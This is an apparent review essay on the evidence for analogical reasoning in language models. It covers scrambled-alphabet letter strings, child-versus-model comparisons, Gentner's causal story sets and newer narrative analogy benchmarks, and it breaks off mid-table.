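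It also failed all 20 problems that involved repairing a faulty sequence, even though it could use code. Webb and colleagues classified 14 of these answers as following a valid alternative rule. One of Hodel and West's problems of this type shows how that can happen:

```
xlwrt  ->  xlwft
tjphg  ->  ?
```

The intended rule is to replace whichever letter breaks the sequence, which gives tjqhg. But r is also five places after f in the shuffled alphabet, so the change could be read as "move the odd letter back five places". Applying that rule to p gives tjvhg. A program that subtracts positions and applies the same difference to the new string will always produce tjvhg, so the method that helps on successor problems can give an unintended answer here.

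Lewis and Mitchell had already answered the preprint. They argued that solvers don't need to work out that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. Solvers only need to understand the general idea of one thing following another and apply it to the given alphabet, which people can do by looking along the printed row. They added that counting goes against the purpose of letter-string problems, since Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately excluded problems that depend on arithmetic with letter positions.

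Their own comprehension checks partly support them. GPT-4 could always name the next letter in a new alphabet, so it had the concept of succession and could apply it without code. Their analogies with no generalizations used single steps, so the counting argument explains their results less well than Hodel and West's, whose problems often required the solver to notice a jump of two.

But in the checks, GPT-4 received a relation and one letter and had to supply the other letter, which is only part of what a letter-string problem requires. The solver must also find the relation between two given letters, and GPT-4 scored 10.8 percent on that task. Webb and colleagues treat finding the relation as a separate skill that supplies the inputs to analogy. That is reasonable on Gentner's account, in which mapping begins once the relations are in place. It is much less convincing for letter strings,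 because Hofstadter and Mitchell designed them to test how a solver arrives at a good description.

The code result rules out the simplest version of the critics' view, that the model was only repeating answers to similar problems. GPT-4 worked out which positions to compare and what to do with the difference, which is part of solving the analogy. But it did so by converting an unfamiliar alphabet into familiar numbers. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms. That is true, but GPT-4, unlike people, needed the conversion to solve these problems.

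Difficulty with counting also can't easily explain why GPT-4's score on the digit matrices fell by a third of the full scale when the gap was moved. Moving the gap adds nothing to count, and GPT-4 could identify where the gap was. The 2025 reply deals only with alphabets, so it doesn't explain this drop.

### Children, adults and a row of keyboard symbols

Hodel and West also imagined giving letter-string problems to adults and children. The adults would do better, they wrote, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new problems. On this view, comparing raw scores can't settle whether a solver has the ability at all. It is more useful to look at how well each solver maintains its own score when the material changes.

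Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, made that comparison with real children. (Mitchell is one of the authors, so the study isn't independent of the earlier critique.) They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models on five short problems in the Latin alphabet. They then gave everyone matching problems in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of twelve keyboard symbols:

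```
* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :

* @  ->  * %
~ $  ->  ?
```

The symbol after @ is %, and the symbol after $ is {, so the answer is ~ {. The average percentages correct were:

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

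GPT-4o did much better than the children when the problems used the Latin alphabet, but much worse when they used symbols. The children found the problems hard, but changing the alphabet made little difference to them.

The test conditions differed between people and models. Everyone got the alphabets in the same order with nearly the same rules each time, so practice may have helped people maintain their performance. The models could also benefit from earlier problems, since their input included all of those problems and their own answers, and they got a worked example that the children didn't. But the researchers limited the models to ten tokens per answer, which left no room for written reasoning. The models also received the Greek letters as names (alpha, beta), while people saw the characters.

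Stevenson and colleagues also gave the models two simpler tasks that bear on the counting dispute. In one, the models had to say which letter comes one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly at this with the symbols, so its poor score on the symbol analogies may well come from trouble finding positions, as Webb and colleagues would predict. Claude did about equally well at it in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score dropped from 68 to 46 percent. Trouble finding positions can't explain that drop.

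The other task tested one rule at a time. All four models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the order. With the symbols, they all had trouble moving back one place or forward two, and sometimes even forward one. Hodel and West had found a similar pattern with GPT-3, which handled repeated letters well and missing ones badly. In both studies, the models had trouble using an order they had just been given.

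Stevenson and colleagues published the final version of the paper in 2026, but they tested models from 2024, none of which is a reasoning model. Lewis and Mitchell also left reasoning models for later work. Both studies are therefore good evidence of how models answered without intermediate steps, but they give little indication of what newer models can do.

### The same alphabet in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, returned to the scrambled-alphabet problems from the 2025 reply. They tested five newer models from different companies. Each model solved 600 problems at each interval, 100 of every type. The percentages correct were:

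| Model | Developer | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | OpenAI | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | Moonshot AI | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 58.7 | 29.5 |

The 97 online participants in the 2025 reply averaged 51.5 percent at an interval of two. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4 without code had scored 21.7 percent on this benchmark. So the failures of 2023 and 2024 came from particular models and ways of testing them, and a shuffled alphabet is not a lasting barrier for language models in general.

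GPT-5.4 was also consistent across problem types, with a lowest score of 93 percent, for extending sequences at an interval of two. Other models did much worse on some types. At the same interval, Kimi-K3 repaired 48 percent of the faulty sequences, GLM-5.3 repaired 7 percent and Qwen3.8-27B repaired 3 percent. GPT-4 with code had also failed on these problems, but most of its answers had followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the intended answer and didn't classify the errors, so some of these low scores may reflect a different reading of the problem.

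The new scores don't resolve the argument about counting. Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, and even without code, a model that writes out intermediate steps could number the letters in text. GPT-5.4 may have succeeded because it could now keep track of positions, which would support Webb and colleagues' argument. But it would have the same accuracy if it had instead become better at using an unfamiliar order directly, which is the ability Lewis and Mitchell wanted to test.

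No model was tested on the ordinary alphabet, so the drop caused by the new order can't be calculated. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which could have lost at most three points, but it matters a lot for GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 scored 60 percent on the ordinary alphabet, that would mean it is weak at the task, not that the new order lowered its score.

Hodel and West put the alphabet online in 2023, and the code for generating these problems is also public, so the newer models may have trained on some of this material. The poor results of some models suggest that exposure alone wouldn't be enough to solve the problems. Using a fresh alphabet for each problem would take little extra work, and it would both remove the doubt about exposure and show whether the scores depend on this particular letter order. Long and colleagues list other alphabets and combined transformations as future work. They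 tested no symbol alphabets, and their problems included none of the generalizations that had brought human scores down to about a third.

The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The students in Hodel and West's study solved problems of the same kind, with the same alphabet and interval, about as well as ordinary ones, after seeing an extra example that introduced the new alphabet. The online participants behind the 51.5 percent figure saw only one example, which didn't use the new alphabet, and they did significantly worse at an interval of two than others did at an interval of one. People given a proper explanation of the task might score well above 51.5 percent.

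The scoring also lowers the human average. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample, about 39 percent of people's errors followed a defensible alternative rule. If the same share applied to the online participants, accepting those answers would raise their average from 51.5 to about 70 percent. That would put them ahead of Qwen3.8-27B as well as GLM-5.3, unless the models' alternative answers were also accepted. They would still be far behind GPT-5.4.

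## Can models tell when two stories share the same causal structure?

The stories that Gentner and colleagues wrote for their 1993 study center on causes, a kind of higher-order relation that letter strings and digit grids leave out. In 2022, students were much better than GPT-3 at matching these stories. By 2024, the best models tested on them scored about as well as students, but the test is small and public, and it contains non-causal clues to the answers.

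### How the stories are built

Each set has a source story and four possible targets. In the best-known set, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla with arrows that have no feathers, and he misses. Karla realizes that he wants feathers and gives him some of hers, and he is so grateful that he promises to leave hawks alone. The targets vary the characters and the causes:

| | Similar characters | Different characters |
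|---|---|---|
| Same causes | A sportsman attacks an eagle and misses. She gives him feathers, and he promises to stop attacking eagles. | A country attacks its neighbor and fails. The neighbor sells it computers, and it promises to stop attacking. |
| Different causes | An eagle gives a sportsman feathers to win his promise. He later shoots her with a bolt that carries them. | A country sells its neighbor a computer to win a promise of peace. The neighbor later attacks with missiles guided by such computers. |

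Near-analogy problems use the two stories in the left-hand column, and far-analogy problems use the two in the right-hand column. The candidates in each column share their characters and most of their events, as the two sailor stories do. The researchers also used synonyms, such as "sportsman" for "hunter" and "bolts" for "arrows", so that repeated words wouldn't reveal a match.

### What people remember and what they judge a good match

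Gentner and colleagues tested whether the stories that remind people of each other are also the ones they consider good matches. In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 source stories mixed with 12 unrelated ones. A week later, they read one new story for each source story and wrote down any earlier story it brought to mind. Another 20 people rated how sound each match was, from 1 to 5.

| New story compared with the source | Source recalled | Rating as a match |
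|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, same causes | 56% | 4.41 |
| Similar characters, different causes | 53% | 2.70 |
| Different characters, same causes | 12% | 4.16 |
| Different characters, different causes | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters made recall about five times as likely but hardly changed the ratings, while shared causes raised the ratings but hardly changed recall. Across all 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between recall and ratings was close to zero (0.008). In another experiment, stories that shared characters with the source but almost none of its plot brought it to mind 17 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for far analogies.

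The students might not have taken in the causes when they first read the stories. To check, the researchers had 27 more students read the same material and, a week later, choose which of two new stories better matched one they had read. Students who chose between the two near stories were right 82 percent of the time, so they must have remembered the causal structure. Those who chose between the two far stories were right 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-3 was later tested on the same far choices, but with the source story included in the prompt.

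Gentner and colleagues modeled this pattern with a two-stage computer program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". The first stage counts how often each kind of predicate occurs in a story and finds stories in memory with similar counts. This is quick, but it ignores which event caused which. The second stage compares the structure of the few stories that get through. The first stage therefore tends to filter out far analogies before the second can compare their causal structure.

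The program's second stage could already distinguish good matches from bad ones. The researchers tested it on nine of the story sets, and it scored the correct far story above the near story with the wrong causes every time. But they had first translated the stories by hand into structured statements like REFUSE(captain, sailor). A language model gets only the prose, so it has to identify the causes itself.

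*Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) still described most human remindings as driven largely by surface similarities such as characters and settings. Experts are a partial exception because, in their own field, they are more often reminded of problems with the same structure.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 against the students

In the study by Webb and colleagues, each of the 54 students judged nine near problems and nine far ones. GPT-3 answered all 18 near and 18 far problems twice, once with the candidates in each order, for a total of 72 answers.

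The students clearly did better than GPT-3, whose odds of choosing correctly were 0.37 times theirs (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.63). The paper gives p-values instead of scores for GPT-3, but these correspond to 27 out of 36 correct answers on near analogies and 24 out of 36 on far ones, or 71 percent overall. Together with the odds ratio, this implies that the students scored about 87 percent.

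GPT-3's score on far analogies was not significantly above 50 percent (p = 0.065), and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had particular trouble comparing stories across domains. This evidence is weak, because GPT-3 got only three more answers right on the near analogies. It also got 24 far analogies right, twice as many as expected from guessing evenly among the three permitted replies.

However, GPT-3 could choose the right story for a poor reason. In the far version of Karla's story, it picked the correct country and explained that both stories involved "offering something of value to an antagonist in exchange for a promise". Karla made no such bargain. She offered the feathers first, and the hunter then made his promise out of gratitude. The description fits the wrong story better, because there the country sells a computer to get a promise of peace.

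Webb and colleagues then tested GPT-4 by typing the same 72 problems into the ChatGPT website. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the near analogies and got 27 of the 36 far ones right, reliably above 50 percent.

The explanation quoted from GPT-4 is much better. In the source story, a hospital patient daydreams about food instead of cleaning his room. By the time a nurse offers him gingerbread for passing the inspection, he has too little time left to clean. In the correct target, a student named Karen daydreams about Hawaii and is already too far behind when her father offers her a trip there. In the wrong target, he makes the offer earlier, and she fails because she spends the last weeks of school dreaming about the trip. GPT-4 chose correctly and pointed out that the two failures had different causes. This is only one example, but the stories were written to test that distinction.

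### Moving the right answer to second place

Lewis and Mitchell examined the data behind GPT-4's far-analogy score and found that the score depended on which story came first. They repeated the far problems with another version of GPT-4 and recruited 245 people online, rejecting five who failed attention checks. Each person judged six problems.

| Solver | Correct story first | Correct story second | Total |
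|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tested by Webb and colleagues | 16 of 18 (89%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| GPT-4, tested by Lewis and Mitchell | 18 of 18 (100%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| People | 292 of 373 (78%) | 272 of 347 (78%) | 564 of 720 (78%) |

GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants in the second test, but some of its correct answers probably came from a tendency to choose whichever story came first. It chose correctly in both orders for only 13 of the 18 sets (72 percent). The participants saw each problem in only one order, so the equivalent figure for them is unknown, but it couldn't be higher than 78 percent.

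The order effect is a little uncertain because there were so few stories. In the second test, GPT-4 got five sets right only when the correct story came first, and none only when it came second. If order made no difference, five such sets would all favor the same position about one time in 16. The earlier data show the same pattern, which makes a real effect more likely, although both tests used the same stories.

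### Sentences that line up

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that in many of the sets the correct story follows the source almost sentence by sentence, while the wrong one doesn't. In one set, the source is about a mule named Julius who finds some pears, and the targets are about a girl named Cindy who finds some records:

| Sentence | Julius | Cindy, correct story | Cindy, wrong story |
|---|---|---|---|
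| 1 | Finds pears | Finds records | Finds records |
| 2 | Suspects they are rotten | Suspects they are bad | Can't afford them |
| 3 | Wants some, to test his guess | Wants to buy them, to test her guess | Gets over her disappointment |
| 4 | They are too high up | They are too expensive | Decides they are probably boring |
| 5 | Is too weak to jump | Can't afford them | Wouldn't listen to them anyway |
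| 6 | Is disappointed | Is disappointed | |
| 7 | Falls asleep and dreams of pears | | |

The two stories about Cindy differ in causal structure. In the first, she wants the records because she suspects they're bad, which is also why Julius wants the pears. In the second, she decides the records are boring because she can't have them, like the fox with the grapes in Aesop's fable. But a solver could pick the correct story without considering causes, just by noticing that its sentences line up with those of the source.

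To remove this clue, Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct story in every set and left the source and the wrong story unchanged. The new version of Cindy's story has three sentences instead of six. GPT-4's score fell from 86 to 72 percent, and the human score from 78 to 70 percent.

The drop looks bigger for GPT-4, but it amounts to five answers out of 36, and the researchers say the set is too small to tell whether GPT-4 was really more sensitive. The human drop is much more secure because it rests on 720 answers to each version. Part of it may come from the rewriting. In the new story, for example, Cindy's disappointment is reduced to the word "Sadly", so a reader has less to match with the source. A lower score on the rewritten stories could mean that the analogies got weaker, that solvers had relied on the clue, or both.

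Other evidence also suggests that resemblance alone can produce a high score on this test. Inani and colleagues used BERT, an early language model that turns a text into a list of numbers and doesn't answer questions. They measured how similar two stories were by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. In 14 of the 18 far problems (78 percent), the correct story was closer to the source than the wrong one was. The online participants also got 78 percent right. The differences in similarity were small, and BERT's numbers may reflect something about the order of events. Even so, a score in the high seventies is possible on these stories without explicitly comparing causes.

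### GPT-4o and Llama

Inani and colleagues also tested two large models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, along with a smaller version of each that did worse. The models had to choose between the two stories and could not call them equally good. They were given only far problems. The correct story came first in half of the runs, so a preference for one position should largely have canceled out.

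| Solver | Plain question | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 84.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |

With the plain question, both models scored about as well as the students. The paper reports GPT-3's score from the 2022 study as 67 percent in the text but 75 percent in the results table. The 67 percent matches GPT-3's 24 out of 36 on far analogies. The 75 percent matches both its score on near analogies and GPT-4's early score on far ones, so it may have been copied from the wrong place. The newer models were tested only on far problems, so 67 percent is the right comparison, and the improvement since GPT-3 is larger than the table shows.

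The models themselves read all three stories and wrote hints to help a language model judge them as a person would. The researchers then added these hints to the question and asked for an answer. Both models gained about six points.

It's hard to know what produced this gain. In the prompt that Inani and colleagues print for the first step, the true analogy is always Story A, and they don't describe swapping the order there. GPT-4 had done better when the correct story came first, so the order may account for some of the gain.

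The example hint they give also nearly gives away the answer. It explains that the sailor in Story A takes revenge for an injustice, just as the teacher does, and that the events in Story B feel out of order. The model reads this before choosing. If the researchers had swapped the stories in the second step without changing the hints, the hints would have pointed to the wrong story half the time. The high scores suggest this didn't happen. The researchers may have relabeled the hints to match, or the correct story may have stayed first throughout.

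So the gain could come from writing out a comparison before answering, from the position of the correct story, or from both. Randomizing the order of the stories in the hints would have separated these explanations.

The models still did notably worse than people on four of the sets, including one about a mockingbird. Percy the mockingbird sings all through the warm months, then performs for a squirrel, hoping for food. She refuses to give him any because he is a terrible singer. In the correct target, a mother refuses to lend her son money because the gift he brought her is junk, whereas in the wrong one she refuses because he wasted his time while she was working hard.

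Inani and colleagues suggest that the models may lose track of why the mother is disappointed. Another possible explanation is that Percy's story resembles Aesop's fable of the grasshopper and the ant, in which the ant turns the grasshopper away for wasting the summer. The wrong target, unlike the source, has the fable's ending. A solver that relied on the familiar version would choose wrongly, much as some models reverted to the ordinary alphabet when the prompt gave them a new one. Nobody has tested this, but an easy test would be to change the squirrel's reason to the one in the fable.

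### Which people are the models being compared with?

GPT-4o scored below the students (84.7 percent) but above the online participants (78 percent), so whether it beats the human baseline depends on which group is used.

Motivation is an unlikely explanation. The students received course credit whatever they answered, while Lewis and Mitchell paid their online participants $6 plus a dollar for every correct answer. The online participants also had only six problems instead of 18, and all spoke English as a first language.

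The students' score of 84.7 percent probably covers only far analogies, the one kind the online participants saw. The students also saw near analogies, and Inani and colleagues don't say whether their figure includes them, but the odds ratio from 2022 implies an average of about 87 percent across both kinds. If both baselines cover only far analogies, the mix of problems doesn't explain the gap between them, and the most likely reason is that UCLA students are better at this task than the wider public. They may have more practice with test questions about short passages.

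The answer options also differed. Both groups of people could call the stories equally good, which always counted as a mistake, while GPT-4o and Llama had to pick one. If people chose "equal" on a tenth of the problems, making them pick a story instead would raise their score by about five percentage points, even if they guessed at random. The comparison in the 2025 paper is therefore somewhat unfair to the students, but we can't know by how much without a count of those answers. It supports the claim that the two large models did about as well as people on these stories, but not that they did better.

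### What can 18 published stories show?

With 18 stories, each one is worth 5.6 percentage points. GPT-4o trails the students by less than half a story, and Llama leads them by about an eighth of one. Hints raise scores by roughly one story. The students' lead over GPT-3 on far analogies is more substantial, at about three stories, but the published confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats GPT-3's 72 answers as independent when they all come from the same 18 sets.

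The sets also differ in how clear the right answer is. In the 1993 ratings of a set about a prisoner, people gave the far analogy 5.0 out of 5 and the near story with the wrong causes 1.4. In a set about a cobra, the ratings were 4.6 and 4.2. When people rate the two stories this similarly, a model that chooses the "wrong" one may not be making much of a mistake.

Contamination is harder to assess. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete parts of the stories and found no sign that it had memorized them. They also believed that nobody had put the stories directly on a web page. But the 1993 article is online, and it prints the sets about Karla and Percy in full with each version labeled. The 2022 study reprints Karla's set with the correct answers marked, along with the set about the hospital patient. Later papers printed the sets about Julius and the teacher. At least five of the 18 sets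 have appeared in research papers with their answers, three of them before GPT-4o came out.

GPT-4 still scored 72 percent with the rewritten stories, which it can't have memorized. This is some evidence that it wasn't relying on memory, but only one story in each problem was new. Inani and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have remembered some answers, but they take the gain from hints as a sign of reasoning beyond memory. That argument is weak if the correct story was always first. The models did badly on Percy's set even though its solution had been in print for three decades, which is better evidence that they weren't just recalling answers.

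GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B are also two years old, and neither is a reasoning model. But testing the strongest models of 2026 on the same stories would add little. A perfect score would be only 1.5 stories higher than Llama's score with hints, and the improvement could easily come from having the papers in the training data.

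## Does a gap appear with larger story collections and longer stories?

Computer scientists have built collections much larger than the 18 classic story sets. Three of these collections, from 2023 and 2024, come with human scores, and on all three, people beat every language model in the original tests. The gap between people and the best-known models ranged from about 5 percentage points to more than 60. It was widest where a wrong answer resembled the source more than the right answer did, while story length made much less difference.

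### Three ways to decide what matches

For *STORYANALOGY*, Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023) collected 24,388 pairs of stories, usually two sentences each. They started with 28 examples by their own team and had text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 tested at UCLA, write the rest from science texts, everyday stories and word pairs. Crowd workers then rated each pair from 0 to 3 on two scales, with five people per scale. Entity similarity covers the things and topics in the stories, and relation similarity covers how the things and events are connected.

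| Source | Target | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stream becomes a river and keeps to its path. | A child becomes an adult and keeps maturing. | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Tom gets a key to an entrance, but it is the wrong one. | Jane gets a password to a website, but it is the wrong one. | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| A man's memory is in fragments, and he recalls only flashes. | A man's memories are a mess and make no sense. | 2.7 | 3.0 |

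Cheng and colleagues combine the ratings into an analogy score by dividing relation similarity by one plus entity similarity. The three pairs score 1.75, 1.35 and 0.81. The last pair has the best-matched relations but the lowest score, because its two stories are about the same thing. The score therefore measures far analogy, and good near analogies score low.

Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) built Analogical Reasoning on Narratives (*ARN*) from 2,500 short narratives that crowd workers had written to illustrate 250 proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Each of the 1,096 problems has a source story, a second that illustrates the same proverb, and a third that illustrates a different one.

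The researchers also controlled how much the stories resemble each other. GPT-3.5 listed the characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations in each story, and a program called Sentence-BERT measured how similar the lists were. A wrong story is "near" if it matches the source on at least three of the five lists, and "far" otherwise. For each far analogy, the researchers took the stories that shared the source's proverb and picked the one least similar to the source overall. The original collection had no near analogies, so GPT-3.5 drafted some and the researchers edited them.

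In *ANALOBENCH*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote the analogies themselves. Each writer received a sentence and three random words, and was asked for an analogous sentence that used the words and avoided the original topic. For example, "You can't pour from an empty cup" is matched with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". They sorted 340 sentences into 47 clusters and treated all sentences within a cluster as analogous. GPT-4 then expanded each sentence into stories of about 10 and 30 sentences. In one expansion of the cup sentence, Maria looks after everyone else until she collapses from exhaustion, and a matching story is about an oak that falls. The solver has to pick the matching story from four, and the three wrong ones come from other clusters.

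### Wrong answers that look right

For a multiple-choice test, Cheng and colleagues used pairs with an entity rating below 1 and a relation rating above 2. They added three wrong answers to each. Two were random stories, and one shared its nouns, or similar ones, with the given story. This is one of the questions, slightly shortened:

| Role | Story |
|---|---|
| Source | Carbonic acid in rainwater breaks down rock. Plants grow in the rock. |
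| Correct answer | Salty ocean water erodes metal. Corals thrive on the metal. |
| Similar nouns | The roots of growing plants break up rock. Their acids dissolve it. |
| Random | Plants and animals reproduce. Their population grows. |
| Random | A household puts its recyclables in one container. A company collects them. |

People got 85.7 percent of the questions right, and chance is 25 percent. ChatGPT scored between 29 and 36 percent, depending on the wording of the prompt and the number of worked examples. GPT-3 scored between 33 and 44 percent. One of its best results came when the prompt explained analogy in Gentner's terms.

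The models' wrong choices followed a pattern. ChatGPT picked the story with similar nouns 59.5 percent of the time, the correct story 32.4 percent, and one of the two random stories 8.1 percent. If it had picked the random stories just as often but chosen between the other two by chance, it would have scored about 46 percent. It scored lower because it preferred the story with similar nouns.

Yet these models could often write an analogy. In another test, Cheng and colleagues gave them 40 source stories and asked for an analogous story for each. When the models had no examples to follow, crowd workers accepted 75.8 percent of GPT-3's stories and 70 percent of ChatGPT's as analogies. The writing test had no tempting wrong answer, which may explain some of the contrast.

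Analogical Reasoning on Narratives shows the same weakness in more detail. The human scores come from two research assistants, who each solved 120 problems, 30 of each kind. The last column gives the score for always choosing whichever story Sentence-BERT rates as more similar to the source. Chance is 50 percent.

| Correct story | Wrong story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
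| Near | Far | 98.6 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| Near | Near | 97.2 | 92.5 | 81.3 | 71.5 |
| Far | Far | 96.8 | 57.1 | 50.4 | 12.6 |
| Far | Near | 91.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 did almost as well as the research assistants on near analogies. On far analogies where the wrong answer resembled the original story, it chose the wrong answer 71 percent of the time, so the resemblance misled it.

The "far, far" row is harder than its name suggests. Sentence-BERT scored 12.6 percent there, so it rated the wrong story as more similar to the source in about 87 percent of the problems. The score is low because Sourati and colleagues used the same program to find the least similar correct answer. Both lower rows therefore contain a misleading resemblance, and GPT-4's scores fall in the same order as Sentence-BERT's.

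The design also allows the opposite shortcut: a solver that always picked the less similar story would score 99 percent in the bottom row without understanding anything. UnifiedQA-11B, a smaller model trained to answer questions, scored 74.6 percent in that row, far better than GPT-4, but only 55 to 61 percent in the others. Its high score probably reflects a tendency to pick the less similar story rather than a better understanding of the hardest analogies.

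When Sourati and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt that stated the proverb behind each story before choosing an answer, the GPT models' scores on far analogies rose by up to 30 percentage points, though their scores on near analogies fell. So some of the failures occurred because the models did not identify a story's message unless an example showed how. Even with these examples, the best model scored only about halfway between chance and the human score.

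### Do longer stories widen the gap?

AnaloBench is the only one of the three collections that varies length while keeping the underlying analogies the same. The percentages correct on the four-choice task were:

| Sentences per story | People | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 60.7 | 12.6 |

When stories grew from one sentence to ten, scores fell by 23.5 points for people and 22.6 for GPT-4, so the gap didn't widen. Any extra effect of length on GPT-4 must come from the step to 30 sentences, where there is little evidence. Three people who had not helped build the collection judged 50 problems at each of the two shorter lengths and only 30 at the longest. They answered separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer, which probably made their score higher than a typical person's.

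The human score of 73.3 percent on 30 problems has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 86 percent, which includes GPT-4's 60.7 percent. GPT-4's score is also within the human interval at the other two lengths. GPT-4 scored below humans at all three lengths, so a small gap is likely, but these results can't establish that the gap grows with length.

The figures for the longest stories also conflict. The gap is 28.8 points in the paper's introduction, more than twice the difference in its results table. In a later analysis of only the problems that people had solved, GPT-4 gets 22.7 percent right, apparently 5 out of 22. That would be very unlikely for a model that gets 61 percent right overall.

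The judges said they found the 30-sentence stories easier than the ten-sentence ones because the extra details helped them tell the stories apart. Most of the other models did worse as the stories got longer, and some scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues also found that larger models had little advantage on the long versions.

Comparing the collections gives another reason to doubt that length was the main problem. StoryAnalogy's stories average about 20 tokens, and ChatGPT trailed people there by about 50 points. AnaloBench's longest stories average more than 550 tokens, and GPT-4 trailed by 12.6 points. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough. The choice of wrong answers may help explain the difference, since AnaloBench draws them from other clusters without looking for misleading ones, whereas the other two collections include some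 chosen for their resemblance to the source.

Ye and colleagues also made a much harder version, in which the solver has to find the ten best matches in a bank of 200 stories. When the stories were single sentences, GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better than random selection, but with longer stories it and Claude 2 were close to random. No people attempted this version, because the bank of 30-sentence stories runs to about 110,000 tokens and human testing would have cost too much. The results show a limit of those models but don't establish a gap between them and people.

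### Are the answer keys reliable?

If some answers in the answer key are wrong, people and models will both lose points. Random errors in the key pull every score toward chance, so they tend to shrink a gap rather than create one. They could explain why nobody scores 100 percent, but they are a poor explanation for a model scoring 29 percent where people score 91.

AnaloBench's longer stories probably contain the most errors. All three judges initially agreed on 47 of the 50 single-sentence problems, but on only about 70 percent of the longer versions. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to greater difficulty. But GPT-4 had lengthened each sentence with details that didn't have to match anything in the analogous story, so some analogies may have become weaker or unclear.

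A different problem with the other two collections is that their answers may not require structure-mapping. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, point out that many correct answers in StoryAnalogy copy the grammar of the source. In one pair, a judge makes a sentence for a crime and a doctor makes a diagnosis of a disease. In a preliminary test, the researchers turned each story into a graph of its sentence meanings and picked the answer with the most similar graph. This got about 60 percent right, more than any of the language models tested so far. The shortcut makes the models' low scores look worse, since the models failed even when they could have used the grammar to find the answer. It also means a high score from a newer model would be weak evidence of structure-mapping.

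The carbonic acid question illustrates another limitation. Acid breaks down rock and plants grow in it, just as salt water erodes metal and corals thrive on it. A solver can match these first-order relations without working out whether the breakdown allows the growth, so the question barely tests higher-order relations.

With Analogical Reasoning on Narratives, the doubt is about what the proverbs measure. One source story is about Johnny, who has too many projects and short deadlines. He keeps working as hard as he can, and his boss rewards him with a raise. These are the two candidates:

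- A man has worked hard for ten years without a raise. He asks for one, his boss refuses, and he decides to stop trying.
- A woman is devastated when a relationship ends. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets a man, and tomorrow is their second anniversary.

The woman's story is the correct answer because, like Johnny's, it ends happily after a bad time, while the other man's ends in refusal. But Johnny's effort causes his reward, whereas the woman's good luck comes from a party she didn't want to attend. The two stories don't share the kind of causal structure that mattered in the classic stories, so a solver who rejects this match might be applying Gentner's theory correctly.

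Khojasteh and colleagues found that some matched stories in this collection have the same sequence of events, some share only an outcome, and some express the same rule through opposite events, such as faithful children in one story and unfaithful children in the other. They argue that agreeing on a message is different from aligning two structures. The research assistants agreed with the key 96 percent of the time, which shows that people can recognize the shared messages, but not that they found them by mapping relations.

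### Abstracting the events before comparing them

In the same study, published in March 2026, Khojasteh and colleagues tried to combine language models with structure-mapping. Older matching programs, like the one Gentner's group used, need someone to translate each story by hand. The new system, YARN, has a language model do the preparation. The model first splits a story into events and then describes each event in more general terms. For Johnny's story, some of the results are:

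| Event | General meaning | Evaluation | Part of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny has too many projects. | tasks workload | struggle | main event |
| He keeps working hard. | work dedication | effort | action |
| His boss offers him a raise. | work reward | gain | conclusion |

In the woman's story, the breakup becomes "relationship loss", which is also a struggle and the main event, so it can now be paired with "tasks workload". A separate program does the matching. It takes two events from the source (a and b) and two from the target (c and d) and scores how similar their descriptions are, using the cosine measure from the BERT test of the classic stories:

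```
score = [ cosine(a, c) + cosine(b, d) ] / 2
```

The program starts with a high-scoring pairing and keeps adding compatible ones, matching each event to at most one other. It then selects the candidate with the highest total.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested YARN with two small models of about 8 billion parameters each. The table compares YARN with simply asking the same model to match the events and choose. The YARN rows use the first two kinds of description, general meaning and evaluation.

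| Method | StoryAnalogy | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 37 | 52 | 52 |
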